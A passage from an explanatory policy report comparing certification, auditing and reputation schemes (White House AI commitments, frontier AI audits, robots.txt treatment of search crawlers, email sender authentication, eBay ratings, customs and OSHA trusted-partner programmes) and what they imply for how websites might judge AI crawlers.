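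ISO 14001 is a partial exception, since its auditors work for the firms they audit. But the calculation depends on the chance that a careless firm is exposed, and other records can raise that chance even when the auditor is weak. A compulsory scheme such as the restaurant grades also changes the problem, because it applies to careless firms whether or not they want it and does not rely on careful ones to volunteer.

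### The White House commitments

In 2023, the Biden administration persuaded 15 AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments, including testing their models for dangerous abilities, protecting them from theft and reporting publicly on their limitations. Apple joined in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024.

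The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The average there was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

These scores measure disclosure rather than conduct, because Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had published. A company may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret. Some of the signatories hardly develop models, so a promise to protect model weights meant little for them. Apple had also had only a few months to publish anything about its commitments.

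Even so, signing did not distinguish the companies from one another. OpenAI and Apple could both say they had made the commitments, and an outsider had to work through hundreds of documents to find any difference between them. In the calculation, k, f and q were all close to zero, so even a company that intended to change nothing had reason to sign for a tiny gain. The White House created no way to monitor what the companies did. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that they have been met and require companies to publish it.

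### Audits of frontier developers

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scheme much closer to the successful ones. Independent auditors would check whether the most advanced developers' safety and security claims were true, using confidential information that includes details of training processes, records of safety decisions and interviews with staff.

The proposal has four assurance levels, which describe how far outsiders can rely on an audit. The first matches the best current practice and depends heavily on what the company chooses to provide. The second, which Brundage and colleagues recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, involves more access and covers the company as a whole. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception, but the third and fourth are not yet feasible, so a determined developer might still deceive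 its auditors.

Customers could also misread the levels. A high level means that the audit was thorough, not that the results were good. A developer that did poorly in a second-level audit could still advertise the level, much as websites displayed a privacy seal that visitors took for a general guarantee.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, companies to accept standard terms that stop them from shopping for a lenient auditor, and staff to wait before moving between auditors and the companies they audit. They also call for urgent work on ways to make auditors less dependent on those companies. One way, based on the Gujarat experiment, is to have developers pay into a common fund that assigns and pays the auditors. This would be harder to run for AI because there are only a few frontier developers and few people qualified to audit them, while Gujarat had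 dozens of audit firms and hundreds of plants. A developer may also refuse to show its secrets to an auditor it did not choose.

The plan for withdrawing certification is better than TRUSTe's. Because AI systems change constantly, audit findings would lapse automatically once their main assumptions stopped being true, so auditors would not have to decide to withdraw them from a paying client. A separate body would supervise the auditors and could revoke their accreditation.

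Developers would need a reason to submit to all this, and Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments require their AI suppliers to be audited and to carry insurance for AI risks. That would work when the buyer wants proof of safety, but it would do less for a developer when the buyer resents its restraint, as the Pentagon resented Anthropic's limits. Several of the people who wrote the proposal also work for organisations that test or insure AI systems and could gain business from it, although this doesn't make their comparison with other industries wrong.

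### Certificates already in use

AI developers can already be certified for how they manage AI. The standard, ISO/IEC 42001, was published in December 2023 and works much like ISO 14001, the environmental standard. Anthropic is among the companies certified under it. The certificate covers a company's procedures, and the company pays its auditor. ISO 14001 may have worked partly because American factories also had to publish their emissions. AI developers publish no comparable figures on, for example, how often their models escape control, so outsiders are less likely to find out if an auditor has been misled.

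Fairly Trained, a non-profit that the former Stability AI executive Ed Newton-Rex launched in January 2024, certifies only how AI developers source their training data. A developer qualifies if it has permission to use the data, owns it or uses material in the public domain. A developer that relies on fair use, the American legal exception that allows some copying without permission, does not qualify. The first nine companies certified were mostly small firms that generate music.

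This standard is hard to meet by accident, since a developer that scrapes the web would have to give up most of its data. A developer may find it easier to lie than to comply, because applicants pay a fee and describe their own data, and outsiders cannot easily tell from a finished model what went into it. The main deterrent is probably that a copyright lawsuit could force a company to reveal its records, which would expose both the false statement and the copying.

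The certificate's value depends largely on how much customers fear copyright lawsuits. Anthropic's settlement over pirated books should have increased that fear, while the fair-use ruling in the same case should have reduced it.

The eBay study points to another problem with a standard this strict. Nearly all large developers train on text they have not licensed, so nearly all are uncertified. A developer that obeys every website's refusal, pays for the books it uses and relies on fair use for the rest gets the same result as one that ignores refusals and downloads from pirate libraries. Cloudflare's Verified label can distinguish some of these developers by how they crawl, but it does not cover what they buy or download elsewhere. A second, less demanding certificate for developers that respect refusals would give the more careful developers in this group a way to show their care.

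## What trusted-sender and reputation systems have done

A certificate is a yes-or-no judgment that stands until the next audit. Email providers, by contrast, have long kept a running score of each sender's conduct, and American customs and safety inspectors have tried being less strict with businesses that have proved themselves. Websites mostly did neither with search engines, the closest precedent for AI crawlers.

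### Search crawlers

In *Determining Bias to Search Engines from Robots.txt*, Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2007) examined 2,925 robots.txt files from government, newspaper, university and large-company websites. They counted a crawler as favoured if a file let it into more directories than a crawler the file did not name, and as disfavoured if the file let it into fewer.

| Crawler | Files favouring it | Files disfavouring it |
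|---|---|---|
| Google | 877 | 25 |
| Yahoo | 631 | 34 |
| MSN (Microsoft's search engine) | 349 | 9 |
| Teoma (Ask's search engine) | 13 | 3 |
| MSIECrawler (Microsoft's offline reader) | 0 | 85 |
| CherryPicker (collects email addresses) | 0 | 37 |

Websites favoured the search engines that people used most. Across Google, Yahoo, MSN and Ask, the correlation between market share and favour was 0.93, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Four companies are too few to prove much, but better conduct is unlikely to explain why websites favoured Google so much more than Ask, because all the major search engines had adopted robots.txt.

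Sites singled out programs that collected email addresses, although such programs are unlikely to obey a robots.txt file. They also treated two Microsoft crawlers in opposite ways. No file favoured MSIECrawler, which downloaded a bookmarked page and everything it linked to for offline reading. As with GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot, site owners seem to have judged crawlers by their purpose rather than by who ran them.

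The favouritism may have been less common than these figures suggest. Kolay, D'Alberto and colleagues, in *A Larger Scale Study of Robots.txt*, surveyed about 6 million sites for Yahoo and found no significant preference for any search engine. The first sample was mostly large institutions, which probably write more detailed files than ordinary sites. But later researchers disagree about what the Yahoo study found. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues take its main result to be equal access for the top two engines, from which we could infer nothing about small engines. Nagel (2022), in *The robots.txt standard*, counts the study as further evidence of favouritism.

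Nagel, an engineer at Common Crawl, checked 10,000 highly ranked domains in 2022, of which about 7,600 had a readable robots.txt file. Only 38 of them completely refused Googlebot, 55 refused Microsoft's Bingbot, and 78 refused any crawler they did not name. A new search engine would therefore have been shut out of about 1% of these sites, compared with 0.5% for Google. AhrefsBot was refused most often, by 318 sites. It gathers data for search marketing and sends sites no readers, so these refusals also fit the theory that site owners care mainly about traffic.

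New engines found ways around even this small disadvantage. Apple announced in 2015 that its crawler, Applebot, would follow the rules for Googlebot and ignore the general ones when a file did not name it. By Nagel's count, this reduced the number of sites closed to Applebot from 75 to 43. The same policy reduced the number closed to Neeva, a small search engine, from 79 to 39. Brave does not identify its search crawler at all, explaining that "we must avoid discrimination from websites that allow only Google", though the crawler does skip pages closed to Googlebot.

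Brave's policy of not identifying its crawler shows how favouring a few well-known names can leave a gatekeeper with less information. A site cannot block Brave's crawler by name or reward it for behaving well. In *Combating AI Bots*, a post on Brave's community forum, the hosting manager for two very large discussion sites asked the company to identify its crawler or publish its addresses, because they could not distinguish it from the enormous amount of other bot traffic coming from data centres. The manager accepted Brave's original reasoning but argued that AI crawlers had made it obsolete.

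Unequal permission also explains only part of Google's lead. Cloudflare's *Google’s AI advantage* reports that Googlebot successfully fetched pages more than three times as often as Bingbot over two months. In Nagel's data, hardly any more sites refused Bingbot than Googlebot, so Microsoft may just crawl less. Many smaller sites give a new crawler the same permission as established ones. Mehri and colleagues found that 467 of their 569 start-ups had no rule naming any AI crawler, and none of the 569 refused all crawlers.

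### How email came to judge senders

Email providers also began by refusing unwanted senders. In the late 1990s, anti-spam groups started to publish lists of internet addresses that sent spam, and many mail servers refused all mail from listed addresses. This often hurt legitimate senders. A small business could have its mail refused because it shared a server with a spammer, while the spammer moved to another address or sent messages from hijacked home computers.

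Providers could not judge senders by name, because email's original design lets anyone write any address on the "From" line. Three standards, which came into use between about 2004 and 2012, dealt with most of this problem:

1. Under SPF (Sender Policy Framework), the owner of a domain such as shop.example publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. The receiving provider checks that a message came from one of them.
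2. Under DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the sender signs each message on behalf of its domain, using a pair of linked keys as a crawler does under Web Bot Auth.
3. Under DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance), the domain that passed one of those checks must match the one the reader sees on the "From" line. The domain's owner can ask providers to reject messages that fail, and can receive reports of them.

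These standards establish who sent a message, but a spammer can pass all three by registering a domain and setting it up properly. Spammers were among the early adopters of SPF. But once nobody else can use a sender's name, providers can track how many recipients report that sender's messages as spam and how many of the messages go to addresses that don't exist. They deliver mail from senders with good records to the inbox, and send the rest to the spam folder or refuse it.

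Providers had to be able to verify who sent a message before they could reward careful senders. Suppose a careful shop sends 1,000 messages and one recipient reports it. An impostor sends another 1,000 in the shop's name, and 50 recipients report those. A provider that cannot tell the two apart sees one sender with 51 complaints in 2,000 messages, or about 2.6%. Once it can verify the sender, it sees that the shop's rate is 0.1% and that the other messages are forgeries. If the provider had favoured the shop's name before it could verify senders, it would have favoured the impostor's messages too, and the shop's good reputation would have made its name more attractive to forge.

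The final step was to make identification compulsory. In October 2023, Google and Yahoo announced rules that took effect in February 2024. All senders to Gmail now needed SPF or DKIM. Anyone sending Gmail users more than about 5,000 messages a day needed both, along with DMARC and an easy way to unsubscribe from marketing. These bulk senders also had to keep spam complaints below 0.3% of messages. Yahoo's requirements were much the same.

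Google later reported that Gmail users received 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a fall of 65%. This suggests many senders will identify themselves if a large enough gatekeeper insists. The drop does not show that people received less spam, because spam from a properly configured domain counts as authenticated. A sender could also satisfy the DMARC rule with the weakest setting, without asking providers to act against forgeries.

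Web Bot Auth could give crawlers the same kind of identity that email senders have, but gatekeepers would find crawlers harder to score. Email providers get a steady supply of evidence about each sender because recipients can report spam with a button. Website owners could report how a crawler behaves on their sites, but not what its developer does with the pages afterwards.

### Why newcomers have to wait

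A company that starts sending email from a new domain usually has to "warm it up" by sending a few messages at first and more as its record grows. This is a nuisance for an honest newcomer. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) sets out the economic argument for it, by studying what happens to cooperation when people can discard a bad reputation by changing their names.

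In their model, players meet in random pairs and each decides whether to cooperate or cheat. A player's payoff depends on both choices:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 1 | −1 |
| Player cheats | 2 | 0 |

After each round, some players leave and new ones replace them. Everyone can look up what each name has done before. If players have to keep their names, cooperation is easy to sustain, because the others can punish a cheat in the next round. A player gains 1 by cheating and loses 2 when punished.

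However, if a new name is free, a cheat can return under one and look exactly like a newcomer. The table shows what an established player earns over two rounds if it meets other established players in both.

| How players treat a new name | Player cooperates twice | Player cheats, then returns with a new name |
|---|---|---|
| They trust it | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| They cheat it once, then trust it | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 − 1 = 1 |

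If established players trust newcomers, a player can profit by cheating and returning under a new name, so the trust cannot last. Under the convention Friedman and Resnick call "paying your dues", newcomers cooperate in their first round while established players take advantage of them. This penalizes newcomers who have never cheated, but it stops cheats from gaining by starting again.

This suspicion can have a fairly small effect on payoffs. Suppose 10% of players leave after each round. A cheat then has a 90% chance of staying in the game long enough to face dues. If it meets an established player, which is also 90% likely, it loses 2 through the dues. If it meets another newcomer, it loses 1, because as an established player it could have taken advantage of that newcomer. The expected loss is 0.9 × (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1), or 1.71. Since cheating gains only 1, established players can deter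 it by demanding dues in 59% of rounds. The average payoff is then about 0.95 per round, compared with 1 if everyone always cooperated.

Punishing newcomers only after a round in which somebody cheated would be fairer to them if nobody ever made a mistake, but in a large group somebody does in almost every round, so newcomers are punished anyway. Friedman and Resnick proved that when the group is large and mistakes happen occasionally, no stable convention produces significantly more cooperation than paying dues.

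This result gives websites a legitimate reason to be wary of unfamiliar crawlers. A scraper can change its User-Agent header for free and register a new domain for a few dollars, so a site that trusted every new name would let blocked scrapers return. For a good record to be worth keeping, sites have to treat all newcomers with some suspicion, including honest ones.

But in the model, suspicion of a newcomer that cooperates ends by its second round, when it has the same standing as everyone else. The prospect of losing that standing deters cheating. A site that refuses crawlers with long, clean records as firmly as new ones imposes dues that never end, so a crawler has nothing to lose by changing its name. In the payoff formula, a policy based on dues would start r at zero for a new crawler and raise it as the crawler's record grew. LinkedIn's robots.txt file, which Nagel quotes, refuses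 every crawler it does not name but gives an email address where operators can apply for access. The file does not specify what an applicant has to show.

The form of the dues also matters. Friedman and Resnick found that it is better for newcomers to give something to established players than for everyone to start with small, cautious exchanges, because the caution benefits nobody. A site that slows down a new crawler gains little beyond some saved bandwidth, whereas one that charges the crawler a fee gets the money.

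Fees have a different drawback, because the same fee deters some players much more than others. Suppose a wealthy player feels the loss of each unit of money only a hundredth as much as a poorer one does. The fee for a new name would have to be over 100 to stop the wealthy player from cheating and paying again. If 10% of players leave each round, a player can expect to stay for ten rounds and earn about 10 in total, so the poorer player would never join. Likewise, a charge large enough to discipline a leading AI developer could keep start-ups and university researchers off the web.

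Friedman and Resnick's preferred solution is to let people commit to one name. An intermediary checks an applicant's identity and issues a single pseudonym for a particular setting, such as an auction site. A cryptographic technique called a blind signature lets the intermediary do this without learning which pseudonym the applicant received. They compare it to signing the outside of a sealed envelope that has carbon paper inside, which copies the signature onto a letter the signer never reads. Players trust these names and distrust all others, so a cheat cannot start again under a new name, and honest newcomers no longer have to accept worse treatment until they have earned trust.

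For crawlers, this could help small operators who want to prove good conduct without revealing who they are. It would be less effective against companies, which can set up subsidiaries and apply again. A company can also run an obedient crawler under its own name while buying other pages from an undeclared scraper. The model does not allow for this use of two identities at once.

### What a good name earned on eBay

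The theory requires an established name to be worth something. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006) measured that value in a field experiment, reported in *The value of reputation on eBay*. One of the researchers, John Swanson, was an experienced dealer in vintage postcards with more than 2,000 favourable ratings and one negative. He also opened seven new accounts.

Swanson prepared 200 pairs of similar lots of postcards. He randomly assigned one lot in each pair to be sold under his established name and the other under a new one, and he listed the two in different weeks so that buyers would not compare them. He gave every buyer the same service. Earlier studies had compared different sellers, so any difference in what buyers paid could have reflected better photographs and quicker replies rather than the seller's reputation.

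Buyers were willing to pay about 8.1% more for lots from Swanson's established account than for lots from the new accounts, though the plausible range runs from roughly zero to 19%. The established account sold 63% of its lots, and the new accounts sold 56%. Some buyers may have been responding to their own experience with Swanson rather than to the public ratings. People who had already left him feedback made up 24% of the bidders on the established account's lots, compared with 11% on the new accounts' lots.

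At that rate, an established seller earns about $1.20 extra on a $15 lot. A seller who kept the money and never sent the postcards would gain about $15, so the theft would have to put the premium on at least 13 future sales at risk to be deterred. A busy dealer would easily make that many sales, so the risk should be enough if buyers notice the theft.

eBay buyers may not have noticed negative comments about sellers. In a second experiment, Resnick and colleagues bought lots from three of the new seller accounts and left one or two negative comments on each. Over 35 more pairs of lots, the accounts with complaints sold 14 and similar accounts without them sold 16, a difference that could easily be chance. The lots from accounts with complaints sold for no less. Resnick and colleagues suspect that most buyers never opened the page with the comments. Next to each item, eBay displayed only the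 seller's positive ratings minus the negative ones, and this number was almost the same for both groups. They cite a later study that found negative ratings began to affect prices only after eBay started displaying the percentage of positive ratings in 2003.

A gatekeeper that keeps records on crawlers could make the same mistake. Few site owners will look up a crawler's history before they write a rule, so a record is likely to matter only if it appears beside the setting that admits or blocks the crawler. eBay's seller badge, which later studies examined, worked this way because buyers saw it without having to look anything up.

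### Trusted importers

Governments have tried to reward good records with lighter inspection. In November 2001, two months after the September 11 attacks, US customs launched the Customs-Trade Partnership Against Terrorism (C-TPAT). An importer that joins has to secure its supply chain, for example by controlling access to its containers. In return, customs lowers the importer's risk score, which should mean fewer inspections and shorter delays at the border.

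Customs initially rewarded importers before checking their security measures. In 2005, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that customs was lowering importers' risk scores after reviewing their paperwork. Customs had visited only about one in ten of the scheme's members to confirm that the measures existed. A smuggler could have described excellent security on the form and received fewer inspections as a result.

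Customs then introduced three tiers, and Congress wrote them into law in 2006. Members whose paperwork has been approved get limited benefits, those that have also passed a site visit get more, and those that exceed the requirements get the most. This is a better design because a company now gets much less from falsely describing its security than from actually having it.

When the GAO looked at the programme again in 2017, it found that members' shipments did not consistently face fewer examinations or shorter waits than other companies' shipments. Customs officials were surprised, and discovered errors in the data they had been using to track the benefits, so members may in fact have been getting through faster. But after 15 years, customs still could not show importers that they would be rewarded for spending money on extra security.

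### Workplaces that escape routine inspection

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has run the Voluntary Protection Programs since 1982. A workplace qualifies if it passes a thorough on-site review and, for the highest status, has injury rates below its industry's average. OSHA then exempts it from routine inspections, though inspectors still come after a death, a serious accident or a complaint. The agency reassesses most members every few years and relies on their own annual reports in between.

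OSHA has often pointed out that members' injury rates are about half their industries' averages. Much of that gap could come from the entry rule. If ten factories had injury rates of 1 through 10, their average would be 5.5. If OSHA admitted the five safest, the members' average would be 3, 45% below the average for all ten, even though no factory had become safer. To find out whether the programme prevents injuries, researchers would have to compare members with similar workplaces that did not join. OSHA commissioned a study of the programme's effects, but the GAO judged it unreliable because of its design and low response rate.

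Auditors were more worried about the members that should have left. The programme grew from 1,039 workplaces in 2003 to 2,174 in 2008. In 2009, the GAO reviewed the files of 30 members where workers had died and found no record of what OSHA's regional offices had done about their status. One workplace had stayed in the programme after three separate deaths in about five years. A death does not prove that an employer was careless, but without written reasons OSHA had little basis for deciding either way. In 2013, the Labor Department's inspector general reported that about 13% of members had injury rates above their industry's average or had received citations for safety violations.

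OSHA was trying to expand the programme while also policing it, and removing a workplace it had publicly called exemplary would have embarrassed them both. TRUSTe let bad websites keep its label partly because they paid its fees. But OSHA charged its members nothing, so an issuer can evidently be reluctant to withdraw a label even when no money is involved.

The case for lighter inspection is still strong where inspectors are scarce. Suppose OSHA can make a total of 100 visits a year to a group of 200 workplaces, half of them trusted. Serious hazards exist at 5 of the 100 trusted workplaces and 30 of the 100 others. The table shows how many hazardous workplaces OSHA can expect to find.

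| Visits to trusted workplaces | Visits to others | Hazardous workplaces found |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 17.5 |
| 10 | 90 | 27.5 |
| 0 | 100 | 30 |

OSHA would find the most hazards in the first year by leaving the trusted workplaces alone, but it would then learn that their standards had slipped only when someone complained or got hurt. Ten surprise visits to those workplaces would reduce the number of hazards found by only 2.5 and give every trusted employer a reason to keep its standards up. A network company could likewise let trusted crawlers in with little checking but occasionally repeat the test that Cloudflare ran on Perplexity and ChatGPT.
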